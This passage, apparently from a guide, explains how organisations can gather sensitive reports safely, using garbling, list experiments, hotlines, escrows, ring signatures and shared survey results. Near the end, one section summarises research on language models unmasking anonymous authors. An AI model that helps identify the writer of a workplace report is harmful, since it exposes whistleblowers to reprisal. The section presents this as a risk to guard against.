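Hard garbling raised reports of threats by 45 per cent, of physical harassment by 290 per cent and of sexual harassment by 271 per cent. All three increases were far too large to be due to chance. The other two changes had no clear effect, though leaving out the team may have slightly raised reports of physical harassment.

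Rapport-building may have worked differently for men and women. After the chat, women reported somewhat more threats and sexual harassment and men somewhat less, but these differences could be due to chance. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that small talk with an unknown woman made some men suspicious. Garbling raised men's reports of threats by 12 points and women's by about 3, a difference that chance is less likely to explain. Garbling also seemed to work better when the interviewer had built rapport and did not ask about the team, though the evidence was firm only for threats.

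Workers who heard about garbling may have responded to the script rather than to the method itself, since the script assured them the system made it safe to report an issue. To check, the researchers added a fourth sensitive question, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave, and asked it directly of everyone. Workers in the garbled versions were no more likely than other workers to answer "yes" to it. This suggests they understood that garbling covered only the earlier questions, though Boudreau and colleagues accept that it doesn't settle the matter.

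Before the harassment questions, the interviewer asked each worker in the garbled versions two true-or-false questions about how garbling worked, and 8.8 per cent got at least one wrong. These workers reported slightly more harassment than the others, so confusion might have inflated the results. When the researchers counted all of them as having answered "no", garbling still raised reports by 3.6 to 3.8 points.

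The truth of the extra reports is the hardest thing to establish, because nobody had an independent record of the harassment. Boudreau and colleagues reasoned that a worker might falsely accuse a supervisor in the hope of taking his job, which usually required eight years of schooling. But garbling did not consistently have more effect on workers with that much schooling. This makes ambition a less likely motive for lying, but workers could have had others, such as a grudge.

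*Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned follow-up experiment that addresses several of these doubts. The researchers report that they had already repeated the main result in a community survey and a pilot. The new experiment was to cover 5,377 workers in three to five factories, with fieldwork from December 2025 to February 2026. It would give everyone similar reassurances and compare a version that alters 20 per cent of answers with one that alters only 1 per cent. If workers understand how the protection works, they might report more at 20 per cent, although some may be content with any deniability at all. The survey would also ask about fatal accidents at the factory, which the researchers could check against newspaper reports.

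### What the garbled answers told the company

After correcting for the altered answers, the researchers estimated that 13.5 per cent of workers were reporting threats, 5.7 per cent physical harassment and 7.7 per cent sexual harassment. Workers' answers to direct questions from interviewers suggest that far fewer had used the company's own reporting channels: about 3.7 per cent for threats, 1.0 per cent for physical harassment and 1.9 per cent for sexual harassment.

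Most versions also recorded each worker's team, which let the company see that most of the harassment was not the work of a few supervisors. At least one worker reported threats in 72 per cent of the teams, sexual harassment in 40 per cent and physical harassment in 25 per cent. Where one person in a team reported sexual harassment, there was only an 8 per cent chance that a second did. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring two complaints before an investigation would miss most cases.

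That figure probably makes victims look more isolated than they were, because it rests on an average of seven respondents per team, while the teams averaged 53 workers. A second victim could easily have been among the dozens whom the garbled survey did not reach. The company could learn none of this from the versions that left out the team, and the extra privacy brought little clear gain in reporting.

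### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer inside a total. Suppose a company has 400 staff and randomly picks half of them to read four harmless statements:

- I would rather work at home than in the office.
- I would rather work in the office than at home.
- I like the new canteen menu.
- I prefer meetings in the morning.

One group reads a list of four harmless statements, and the other 200 people read the same list with a fifth added, "I want to postpone the launch." Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, the estimated share who want to postpone is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3, or 30 per cent. The harmless statements cancel out because people were assigned to the lists at random.

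A total can still reveal someone's view, since five out of five means they agreed with the sensitive statement and zero means they rejected it. The list above prevents a total of five because nobody can prefer both home and the office. The harmless statements should also concern things the manager doesn't know. If the list included statements about cycling to work and joining before 2020, a manager with a named form could look up those answers and subtract them from the total.

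The method becomes less accurate when people don't count the items. If a quarter of the staff write "2" without reading the list, the difference between the groups shrinks and an estimate of 30 per cent falls to about 23. Boudreau and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that a manager who knows high totals reflect badly on him could tell his staff to report low ones.

The totals also vary a great deal for reasons that have nothing to do with the launch. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.9 in the first group and 1.0 in the second, which is typical of a list this long. The standard error is then:

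√(0.9²/200 + 1.0²/200) = 0.095

The 95% interval runs from about 11 to 49 per cent. If all 400 people answered a direct question honestly, the interval would be 26 to 34 per cent. The list experiment would need about 6,900 people to be that precise. A double list experiment gives everyone two different lists, with the sensitive statement on the first list for half the staff and on the second for the other half, so that everyone contributes an answer about the launch. This roughly halves the number of people required, which is still far more than most companies employ.

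### How much do people usually hide?

The extra noise is worth accepting only if fear distorts direct answers badly enough. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, pooled 30 years of list experiments and compared them with direct questions. The difference in results was typically smaller than ten percentage points, and on some topics close to zero. A later note, *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), American Political Science Review 114(4)*, corrects ten misstated numbers in the article's text but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

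A company would need about 3,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ten-point gap with a list experiment. This assumes the spread of totals given above, and that the group that reads the short list also answers the direct question. For a five-point gap, the company would need more than 12,000 people.

A gap below ten points can still matter. In the Bangladeshi factories, garbling nearly quadrupled reports of sexual harassment, although the increase was less than five points. For a rare and serious problem, a company should therefore look at the ratio between the two figures as well as the difference. Employees may also hide more than the people surveyed in most list experiments, who are members of the public and seldom depend on the questioner for their salary.

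Opposite distortions can also cancel out in an average. Engineers in a cautious team may hide that they want to launch, while those in an ambitious team hide that they want to wait. A list experiment across the whole company could then give the same result as a direct question, even though many people had lied when asked directly.

### Choosing a question

Warner compared randomised response with direct questioning by mean squared error, which is the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias. In one of his examples, 60 per cent of a population belong to a group, and one in ten members deny it when asked directly. With 1,000 respondents and a spinner set at 0.7, randomised response has less than half the mean squared error of the direct question. At 0.6, the spinner adds so much noise that the direct question has the smaller error.

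The same reasoning gives a rough break-even point for each method. The table shows how many percentage points fear would have to shift the result of a direct question before the protected question became more accurate. It assumes that 30 per cent of staff hold the view and that everyone follows the instructions.

| People answering | Hard garbling, g = 0.2 | Randomised response, p = 0.75 | List experiment |
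|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

None of these methods is useful for a group of ten engineers, because randomised response would leave an error of more than 60 percentage points either way. A group that small is better off with identical slips in a box, or interviews by an outsider the staff trust. A company with fewer than about 100 people should normally do the same.

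With a few hundred staff or more, the choice of method depends on what people fear and whom they trust. A direct question on an unmarked form is best for mildly awkward topics, such as the canteen or office hours, and for sensitive ones if staff believe the promise of anonymity. If they don't believe it but trust an outside firm, hard garbling adds the least noise and can be used repeatedly. If they trust nobody, randomised response lets them do the randomising, preferably with their own coins or dice, but it should be used only once. A list experiment makes sense only if there are several thousand respondents and they would find dice or altered records too strange to take seriously.

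Whichever method it chooses, the company should test the instructions on a few people first and ask everyone a question or two to check that they have understood. It can also use the same procedure to ask a question with a known answer. If the survey estimates that 12 per cent of staff worked through a flood last month, and there was no flood, the estimate for the launch may be wrong by a similar amount.

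Such errors distort the estimate most when the problem is rare. Suppose 2 per cent of staff have falsified a test result, and 5 per cent of the rest answer "yes" because they misread the instructions. The survey estimate would be about 7 per cent, and roughly seven in ten of the people counted would be innocent. A direct question might miss some of the staff who falsified results, but it would probably confuse fewer of the others.

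Splitting the results is another common way to end up with too few respondents. If the company divides its 200 engineers into five departments of 40, randomised response gives each department an interval of about 30 points either way. Two departments whose staff hold the same views could appear to differ widely, and a manager could be blamed for a difference that the spinner produced by chance. A single altered answer also doesn't show that anything happened to the person who gave it, so an engineer who wants a particular failed test investigated still needs a way to report it.

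## Setting up an anonymous reporting channel

An employee can use the channel to report that somebody changed the log of the second battery test on 3 March, and that the original is still on the test rig's drive. A manager can check that in an afternoon, and needs only one report to do so. However, one report doesn't show how many people share the concern. A survey can measure that, for example by finding that 38 of 100 engineers want to postpone a launch. A company that receives no reports can't conclude that nothing is wrong.

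### From the first message to the outcome

Suppose a technician saw the change to the log and wants to report it without giving her name. The form should ask what happened, when and where, how she knows, where the evidence is and whether anyone is in danger now. It should also ask who else could know. If only she and one colleague were in the room, whoever handles the report needs to know that before repeating any of it, because the details could identify her.

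The company will have questions for the reporter, and it can ask them without learning who she is. When she submits the form, the system gives her a case number and a password. An investigator leaves questions in the case's mailbox, and she can log in from any device to answer them. She doesn't have to give an email address, but she does have to remember to check the mailbox. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from the customers of a large hotline vendor, found that at the median organisation, reporters returned to only 31 per cent of anonymous reports in 2025. The form must therefore collect enough information for an investigator to start work, and the confirmation page should state when to check for questions.

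Somebody then has to sort the reports by urgency and decide who may see each one. A fault that could start a fire tonight goes straight to whoever can stop the test, while a complaint about parking can wait. If the technician has accused the head of engineering, nobody who works for the accused should handle the case. Two people in different departments should receive every report, so that neither can suppress it alone.

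The investigator should be outside the chains of command of both the reporter and the accused, and no manager in either chain should set the investigator's pay or edit the findings. For an accusation against a senior executive, that usually means using a board committee or an outside firm. Staff should know that an outside firm is still paid by the company and works for it.

A careful investigator starts with evidence that doesn't depend on the reporter. He copies the test logs for the whole quarter, not just those for 3 March, before telling anyone why. He then interviews everyone who worked on the rig and asks the same questions each time. Colleagues might guess that the technician made the report if he left her out or asked about a detail that only she had noticed.

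The company should acknowledge the technician's report within days. When the case closes, the investigator should tell her what he examined, whether he confirmed her report and what will change, although the company may have to keep any punishment private. European Union law gives employers seven days to acknowledge a report and generally three months to give feedback. In NAVEX's data, the median organisation took 28 days to close a case in 2025, a week longer than in 2024. A reporter who hears nothing while her case is open may decide that speaking up was pointless and tell her colleagues so.

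### How hotlines perform

Hotline vendors supply most of the available figures. NAVEX's cover 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations in 2025.

| Measure | Median organisation |
|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 |
| Share of reports that were anonymous | 55% |
| Share of all reports that investigators confirmed, at least in part | 44% |
| The same share for named reports | 50% |
| The same share for anonymous reports | 34% |

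A second hotline vendor, Safecall (2026), puts the anonymous share at 56 per cent. Both vendors' customers are organisations that chose to buy a hotline, so the figures may not hold for employers in general.

NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. This probably inflates the confirmation rate for anonymous reports, because investigators can't telephone an unknown reporter to fill in the gaps. If 20 of 100 anonymous reports were too vague to pursue, and investigators confirmed 34 per cent of the other 80, they would have confirmed about 27 of the original 100.

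The best-known study of whether hotlines help, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, the study found that when a firm's use of its system was one standard deviation higher, it had 3.8 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 9.1 per cent less in settlements. Heavier use was also associated with fewer and smaller government fines.

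*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) compares a firm with many internal reports to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. It concludes that a high number of reports may mean that managers hear about problems early enough to deal with them, and not necessarily that the firm has more problems.

The study was observational, though. A well-run firm may encourage reports and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons, and the firms with busier systems tended to be older and more profitable. The data came from NAVEX, as Welch explains in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*, so the comparison excluded firms without a hotline. The study is still a good reason not to punish a manager for a high number of reports from her department. If her bonus depends on a low number, she can earn it by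 discouraging her staff from reporting.

### False reports

An anonymous reporter risks little by lying, so managers reasonably worry about malicious accusations. Anonymous reports are confirmed less often than named ones, at 34 per cent compared with 50 per cent, which seems to support this worry.

Part of that gap probably comes from what people choose to report anonymously. In NAVEX's data, only 7 per cent of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 83 per cent of all such reports. For discrimination, 40 per cent of reports were anonymous, and investigators confirmed only 32 per cent of the total. A physical hazard, such as a locked fire exit, is easier to establish than the reason somebody missed a promotion. Reports through web forms were more often anonymous than those by telephone (71 per cent against 50 at the median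 organisation), yet investigators confirmed a larger share of them (39 per cent against 33).

An unconfirmed report isn't necessarily a lie. The reporter may have misunderstood what she saw, or be right but unable to prove it. Investigators confirmed just 16 per cent of retaliation complaints, where the outcome often depends on a manager's motive. Even rumours can be useful. Welch says secondhand reports turned out to be more credible than he and others had thought.

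These figures don't measure deliberate lying, but they give an idea of how much work a channel involves. A company of 1,000 people that matched NAVEX's medians would receive 16 or 17 reports a year, about nine of them anonymous. It would confirm about three of those nine and investigate up to six others without confirming them. That is not much work if one of the three confirmed reports concerns a falsified safety test.

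An unconfirmed accusation can do a lot of harm to the accused. The company should check records before it confronts or suspends anyone, limit who knows the accused person's name, and tell anyone it clears that the case is over. It should punish reporters only for claims they knew were false. If it also punished honest mistakes, people would wait to report until they had proof, which many employees already believe they need.

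### Aviation's confidential reports

People who report to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System give their names. The system began after a plane crashed into a mountain in 1974. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, investigators found that another airline's crew had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own crews, but nobody had told the other airlines.

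The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots or suspend their licences, pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so pilots send their reports to an agency with no power over their careers. NASA's analysts can ask the person who filed a report for more detail before they remove identifying details and share it. NASA has collected more than two million reports since 1976 from pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others.

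Reporters also get something in return. Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends too early, but nobody is hurt. If the FAA finds out from another source, it may still record a violation, but it will normally waive the penalty if she meets certain conditions. NASA (2021) sets out several of them:

- She sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have.
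- The FAA had not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The event did not reveal that she was unqualified or incompetent to fly.

The violation must also have been unintentional. A federal regulation quoted in NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using the reports themselves to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

The engineers' company could copy much of this for near misses. It could send the reports to an outside body that has no say over discipline, and promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake. This promise would be weaker than a federal regulation, because a new chief executive could withdraw it.

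But the design wouldn't suit the technician's report. NASA (2017) describes the system as a way to learn and to detect weak signals of danger, not for whistleblowing or enforcement. Once analysts remove the names, other airlines can learn from a report of a confusing instruction, but nobody can use a report to discipline a supervisor who falsified a log. The number of reports also doesn't show how common an error is, because people choose whether to report it.

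### Dissent under one's own name

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has two procedures for staff who disagree with it on a technical question, and both require dissenters to give their names. Employees can use the non-concurrence process while a document is still in draft, but only if they helped write or review it (NRC, 2014). They can challenge the agency's positions through the Differing Professional Opinion programme, which Lochbaum (2015) describes in *Chillin' at the NRC*. The NRC formally evaluates and records objections made through either procedure.

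It makes sense to name the objector in this kind of dispute, because someone who thinks a calculation underestimates the risk of flooding has to explain why, answer the reviewers and perhaps revise the argument. The written objection also remains available after the meeting. A September 2026 letter to the NRC's chairman, published on the Senate Appropriations Committee website (2026), included a request for non-concurrences as part of an inquiry into the agency's sweeping revision of its rules.

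Many of those who used the non-concurrence process thought they had paid for it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gives the results of a survey of these employees from 2013:

| What respondents said about their own case | Share |
|---|---|
| They received a poor performance review afterwards | 75% |
| Colleagues or managers excluded them from work activities | 63% |
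| Managers passed them over for promotion | 25% |
| Supervisors or colleagues verbally abused them | 25% |
| The agency fully considered their views before deciding | 32% |

The survey went only to the small number of people who had filed an objection, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. Some dissenters suffered no obvious harm. An NRC spokesman pointed to a division chief who kept his management job after objecting to a staff paper.

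The agency's inspector general independently examined the performance reviews in 2010 and found several cases in which an employee's score fell in the period right after they objected, but he could not show that the objection caused the drop. The NRC's internal study of reprisals, released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reports these findings and concludes that the data do not prove that reprisal is widespread.

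Before releasing the study, the NRC blacked out the percentages from its surveys of dissenters. It said it had invited so few people that the figures could threaten their anonymity. Lochbaum obtained a copy that showed some of the percentages and worked out that about nine users of the Differing Professional Opinion programme had answered in 2013, and possibly only one in 2016. He argued that the figures identified nobody. But if only one person answered in 2016, the percentages disclose that person's answers, so the NRC had some reason to withhold them.

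The 2015 survey of all NRC staff is better evidence of how the procedures looked to people who had not used them. About a third of staff thought using them hurt a career, and roughly half didn't know. About 62 per cent said they would be willing to use one of the procedures and about 15 per cent said they would not. This conflicts with the Union of Concerned Scientists' claim that only 15 per cent would be willing to use the Differing Professional Opinion programme, unless the two figures come from different questions. Of those unwilling, 82 per cent gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. But 77 per cent of all staff thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC, up from 45 per cent in 1998.

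Reformers disagree about what to change. In *New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short*, POGO, a group that monitors the US government, praises several of the NRC's practices as models for other agencies. It also urges agencies to accept anonymous dissent, allow appeals and publish how many users report retaliation. Lutz and Cole (2025) were more concerned about delay. In *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, which draws on a workshop of former NRC commissioners, managers and staff, they recommend matching the effort spent on each objection to its importance for safety, and finding ways to settle disputes before they escalate. Faster answers would help dissenters who feel ignored, but would do little for those who expect a bad performance review for dissenting.

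### When an investigation gives the reporter away

An anonymous channel can expose the reporter even if nobody leaks anything. Suppose a supervisor has falsified a test and only one technician saw him. The company investigates only when it receives a report, so when investigators arrive, the supervisor knows that the technician reported him.

He can use this in advance by telling her that if anyone investigates the test, he will make sure she never works in the industry again. If she believes him, she says nothing, no investigators come, and he never has to carry out the threat.

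Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyse this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, an organisation that responds too closely to reports receives none, because the accused can tell from its response when to retaliate. Their remedy is to weaken the link between reports and investigations by sometimes investigating when nobody has reported anything and sometimes not investigating a report.

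Suppose a company has 100 teams, and someone reports the supervisor in ten of them. The table compares three policies using illustrative numbers.

| | Investigate only after a report | Investigate 70% of reported teams and 20% of the rest | Investigate every reported team and 20% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports investigated | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Other teams investigated | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Chance that a supervisor under investigation was reported | 100% | 28% | 36% |
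| Rise in the chance of an investigation if someone reports | 100 points | 50 points | 80 points |

Under the second policy, a technician who reports her supervisor raises the chance that he will carry out his threat by only 50 percentage points, because he might have faced an investigation anyway. Deterring her would therefore take a threat twice as severe as under the first policy. The threat also now has a drawback for him, because investigators still come in a fifth of the cases where she stays silent, and he must then either punish someone who did as he asked or show that he was bluffing.

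This protection requires the company to carry out 25 investigations instead of ten and to ignore three reports that may be true. It can't responsibly leave a report of a fire hazard to chance, so the third policy is better for serious dangers. That policy protects reporters less, because a supervisor who escapes investigation can be sure that nobody reported him. The company could reduce the extra work by adding a few questions to audits it already carries out. These audits have to be just as thorough when nobody has complained, or supervisors will soon learn to recognise the ones prompted by a report.

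The model also shows why judging a department by how few complaints it produces is risky. A supervisor may receive the fewest complaints in the company because his staff are too frightened to make them.

### Information escrows

Suppose three technicians have each seen the same supervisor falsify a test. Each has a threshold of two, meaning they would report him only after two others had, so nobody reports him.

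The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a solution in *Information Escrows* (2012). Each technician sends a sealed report to a third party, which holds it until there are three reports about the same supervisor, then sends all three to the investigator together. No technician has to come forward before the others or ask them whether they would join her. The escrow should also hide the order and dates of the reports, or the supervisor might work out who reported first.

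The reports are also more credible because each technician wrote hers without seeing the others. Three people who independently describe the same odd detail are more convincing than three who signed a joint letter, provided they hadn't agreed on their accounts beforehand.

The main weakness is that a true report may never reach anyone. If each technician has a 50 per cent chance of using the escrow, the probability of release depends heavily on the number of reports it requires:

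| Reports required | Chance that the company learns of the problem |
|---|---|
| One | 87.5% |
| Two | 50% |
| Three | 12.5% |

The company receives no report if only one person saw the falsified test. Boudreau and colleagues raised the same objection to requiring two complaints in the Bangladeshi garment factories. An escrow may even reduce reporting if people who would have gone straight to an investigator use it instead and feel they have done their part. It should therefore refuse reports of immediate danger and direct them to someone who can act, and let people release their own reports at any time.

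Requiring several accusations can also change how offenders behave. Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, model a court that adds up separate accusations to decide whether someone has committed at least one offence. When the punishment is severe, witness reports become almost worthless as evidence. An offender has reason to avoid wronging several people at once, so a real victim can expect the other potential witnesses to have nothing to report. She then has less reason to risk an accusation that is unlikely to succeed alone. This result is theoretical, and an escrow for repeated, openly visible misconduct may work much better.

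The escrow has to match reports that describe the same matter in different words, such as "the battery test" and "the overheating on rig 4", which is harder than matching the name of an accused person. It also has to keep out fake reports. If two reports are enough to trigger a release, a supervisor could ask a friend to file a false one against him and see whether it releases a real one. Checking that each reporter is an employee makes this kind of test harder, but the escrow then holds a list of names that a court or a hacker could obtain.

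### How people identify a reporter

People who report wrongdoing often face consequences if they are identified. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* compares surveys of US federal employees from 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report perceived threats or reprisals.

The simplest way to work out who wrote a report is to ask who could have known what is in it. Suppose the technician writes that the supervisor changed the log "just after the fire alarm on Tuesday". Twelve people use the rig, but only two were there on Tuesday, and one of them is the supervisor's friend. She would be safer if she wrote that someone had changed the log in early March, though the investigator would have more to search. But if she complained about the log in a meeting last month, her supervisor will suspect her whatever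 the report says.

Computer records narrow the list further. Forty people may have permission to open the test folder, but the access log might show that only six did so that week, and that one of them copied a file 20 minutes before the report arrived. Office files often contain the name of the last person to edit them, and some colour printers add tiny dots that encode the machine's serial number. It is safer to report from a personal device on a network the company doesn't run, and to describe where a document is instead of attaching it. The company can help by not recording the network addresses of visitors to the reporting site. It should also require independent approval for any search of access logs that might reveal a reporter, and record who requested each search.

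Language models have made it easier to identify authors from text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested this on accounts whose owners they already knew. A model picked out potentially identifying details in one set of posts, searched another set for similar people and compared the most promising candidates. In the most successful test, the method correctly matched 68 per cent of the people, and 90 per cent of the matches it proposed were right. The best method without a language model matched almost nobody at that level of accuracy.

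A workplace report may be only a few paragraphs long, while these online accounts can contain years of posts, so there may be less writing to compare. But the employer has only a few dozen or a few hundred candidates to consider, and may have thousands of emails from each of them, so even a short report may still be traceable to its author.

The technician could ask a language model to rewrite her report in a neutral style. That would hide her favourite phrases but not the facts that only she could know, and Lermen and colleagues' method looked for details of that kind. The service she used might also keep a copy of her draft. It would be better for the report's recipient to write the investigator a summary that leaves out the identifying details.

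A wrong match can hurt someone who never reported anything. Even in that test, one proposed match in ten was wrong. A manager who asks a chatbot which of his staff wrote a complaint may get a confident answer based on very little evidence. The company should forbid all attempts to identify who wrote a report, whether or not the guess is correct.

### Proving membership without giving a name

The company may want proof that a report comes from one of its engineers and not a competitor, while the engineer doesn't want anyone to know which one she is. Ring signatures, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman introduced in *How to Leak a Secret* (2001), can satisfy both.

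The method relies on each engineer having a pair of digital keys: a public key, which everybody can see, and a private key, which she keeps to herself. Anyone can use an engineer's public key to turn one number into another, but only the holder of the matching private key can recover the original number from the result.

Suppose there are three engineers, A, B and C, and B wants to sign a report. In a simplified version:

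1. B runs the report through a standard formula that turns any text into a number. Here it gives 70.
2. She picks a random starting number for A and another for C, and puts them through A's and C's public keys. The results are 25 and 30.
3. The three results must add up to 70, so hers has to be 15.
4. She uses her private key to find the starting number that her public key turns into 15.
5. She sends the report with all three starting numbers, listed in the order A, B, C.

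The company puts the three numbers through the three public keys, gets 25, 15 and 30, and checks that they add up to 70. Making the sum come out right requires a private key, so one of the three engineers must have signed. But A or C could have produced a signature that looked the same, and no amount of computing power would show which engineer signed. The real scheme combines the results through a chain of encryption steps, because a simple sum would be too easy to forge.

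B needs only A's and C's public keys to include them, not their permission or help, and they may never learn that she did. Many employees don't have such a key, which is a practical obstacle. Engineers who use keys to sign their code or log in to servers may already have suitable ones, but the company must not hold copies of the private keys, or it could forge reports itself.

A ring signature can't prove that a report is true. In its basic form it also can't show whether two reports come from different people, so one engineer could sign three reports and satisfy an escrow that requires three people. Later versions add a tag that reveals when the same person has signed twice, without revealing who they are.

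The signature hides B only among people who could plausibly have written the report. If she signs on behalf of all ten engineers but describes a file that only two of them had opened, her supervisor can narrow the suspects to those two.

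## Sharing the results and acting on them

Suppose an anonymous survey finds that six of the ten engineers want to wait. If only the manager sees the count, she learns that most of the engineers want to wait, but each of the six may still believe that few colleagues agree. If the manager reads the count to the whole team, the six also learn that others share their view. A company should therefore decide, before sending out the survey, who will see the results.

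### Why it matters that everyone knows

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose the manager emails the count to each engineer separately, and nobody can tell who else received it. A doubter knows that five colleagues agree with her, but whether she speaks depends on how many of them she expects to speak. If she thinks they haven't seen the count, she will expect them to keep quiet and may do the same. Reading the count aloud makes it common knowledge, because all ten can see the others hearing it.

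Sharing the results can work without changing anyone's mind about the launch. Each doubter expects more people to join her, perhaps enough to pass her threshold for speaking. But common knowledge doesn't remove the penalty for dissent. The six who shared their doubts over lunch knew each other's views and still said yes in front of the director.

Lin (2026), in *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure*, models the difference between informing one person and informing a group. People in the model share a rough idea of what is appropriate, and each combines it with a private impression. Suppose the engineers all start out thinking a two-week delay is reasonable, and weigh that equally with their own impressions. A survey then convinces everyone who sees it that six weeks is right. An engineer who sees it privately expects her colleagues to average four weeks, halfway between two and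 six, because they are still relying on their own impressions. If everyone sees the survey, she expects them to say six.

The model also shows that people's views can differ from their guesses about others' views even when nobody is hiding anything, so such a gap isn't proof of fear. Before any survey, an engineer whose own impression is six weeks would settle on an estimate of four and guess that her colleagues average three. Lin's argument is purely theoretical and doesn't include a boss who might punish dissent.

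### The Saudi experiment

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested what happens when people learn what others privately think. In October 2017 they brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30. The men in each session came from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29.

In an anonymous survey on their phones, the men said whether they agreed that "women should be allowed to work outside the home" and guessed how many of the others in the room would agree. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. 87 per cent agreed, but the average guess was 63 per cent, and 72 per cent of the men underestimated the support in their own session.

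The researchers then showed a random half of the men charts of how the participants in their session had answered. Next, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matched women with jobs. Three to five months later, interviewers phoned the men to ask what had happened since.

| | Men who saw no charts | Men who saw the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Signed their wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
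| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Would sign their wife up for driving lessons | 65.3% | 76.4% |
| Average guess at the share of neighbours in favour | 43.9% | 56.6% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, but the others probably are not. All the results after the first row come from what husbands said by phone, and about a quarter of the original men are missing from them.

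Among men who had not overestimated support, the charts raised sign-ups from 21.4 to 33.5 per cent. Among those who had overestimated it, sign-ups fell from 30.9 to 28.2 per cent, which could be due to chance. This pattern fits with the men reacting to what they learned about their neighbours, but the difference between the two groups' responses was not clear enough to confirm this.

The charts could instead have persuaded some men that women should work. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask for the men's opinions again, so they cannot exclude this. But the effect was about as large among men who had already said they were in favour and so did not need persuading. They also checked whether the men had just given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, 82 per cent agreed when asked directly, and support was 80 per cent in a list experiment.

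In early 2020, a survey company recruiting 291 women for a day of interviewing offered them a choice between telephoning from home and working in a shopping mall for 20 per cent more pay. It told a random half of them about the 82 per cent figure. Of the women who were told, 33 per cent chose the mall and 27 per cent turned up to work there, compared with 18 and 15 per cent of the others.

Both experiments gave people the information privately. The men looked at the charts on their own phones, and the women heard the figure on a telephone call. The experiments show that learning what others think can change behaviour, but they didn't test whether announcing it to everyone at once has a larger effect, as Lin's model predicts.

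### From Riyadh to the office

People in organisations probably misjudge their colleagues' views in the same way. Even men who knew half the people in the room misjudged what the group thought, much as the Princeton students misjudged their friends' views. In a later Saudi survey, men who very often discussed women's work with male friends and relatives underestimated support for it by 4 percentage points on average, while those who very rarely discussed it underestimated support by 40. Talking may correct the error, or people who think they are in a minority may avoid the subject.

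*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* reports that male and female students at King Saud University also underestimated support for women working, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about the effect on families. An employer shouldn't assume that staff who misjudge their colleagues on one question misjudge them on related ones.

The change in behaviour is harder to apply to the engineers. A Saudi man who signed up his wife could expect his own household to benefit, whereas an engineer who objects faces the consequences personally for a delay that would benefit everyone. The Saudi man was worried about his neighbours, so it helped to learn that most of them agreed with him, but a count of colleagues doesn't show the engineer what her director will do. Support in Riyadh was also close to nine in ten, while the engineers are split six to four.

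The Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Shaping gender norms* suggests that organisations experiment with how they communicate staff survey results, but cautions that more research is needed on whether the Saudi effect would appear elsewhere. A company with many teams could run such an experiment by giving the results to a random half of the teams a month before the rest.

### How large the effects usually are

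Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, reviewed 81 papers covering 434 beliefs about other people. Only a fifth of these beliefs were reasonably close to the truth for more than half the respondents. Accurate information usually helped, and in about 40 per cent of the studies it moved people at least halfway towards the right answer.

Behaviour moved less. To compare studies, Bursztyn and Yang use the persuasion rate, which is the share of people who act because of the information, out of those who would not otherwise have acted. When everyone in one group receives the information and nobody in the other does, it is:

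persuasion rate = (share acting with the information − share acting without it) / (1 − share acting without it)

For the Saudi sign-ups, the rate is (0.320 − 0.235) / (1 − 0.235), or about 11 per cent. Across the studies, it ranged from 0 to 50 per cent and exceeded 10 per cent in about a third of them. Most of those higher rates came from studies that measured behaviour immediately after the intervention. When researchers waited, the effects were often moderate or close to zero. On average, there was little sign of a backlash.

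Suppose 100 people in a company have doubts and ten of them already voice them. At a persuasion rate of 10 per cent, publishing the survey would lead nine of the other 90 to speak up. That could be enough to get a failed test investigated, but most of the doubters would stay silent.

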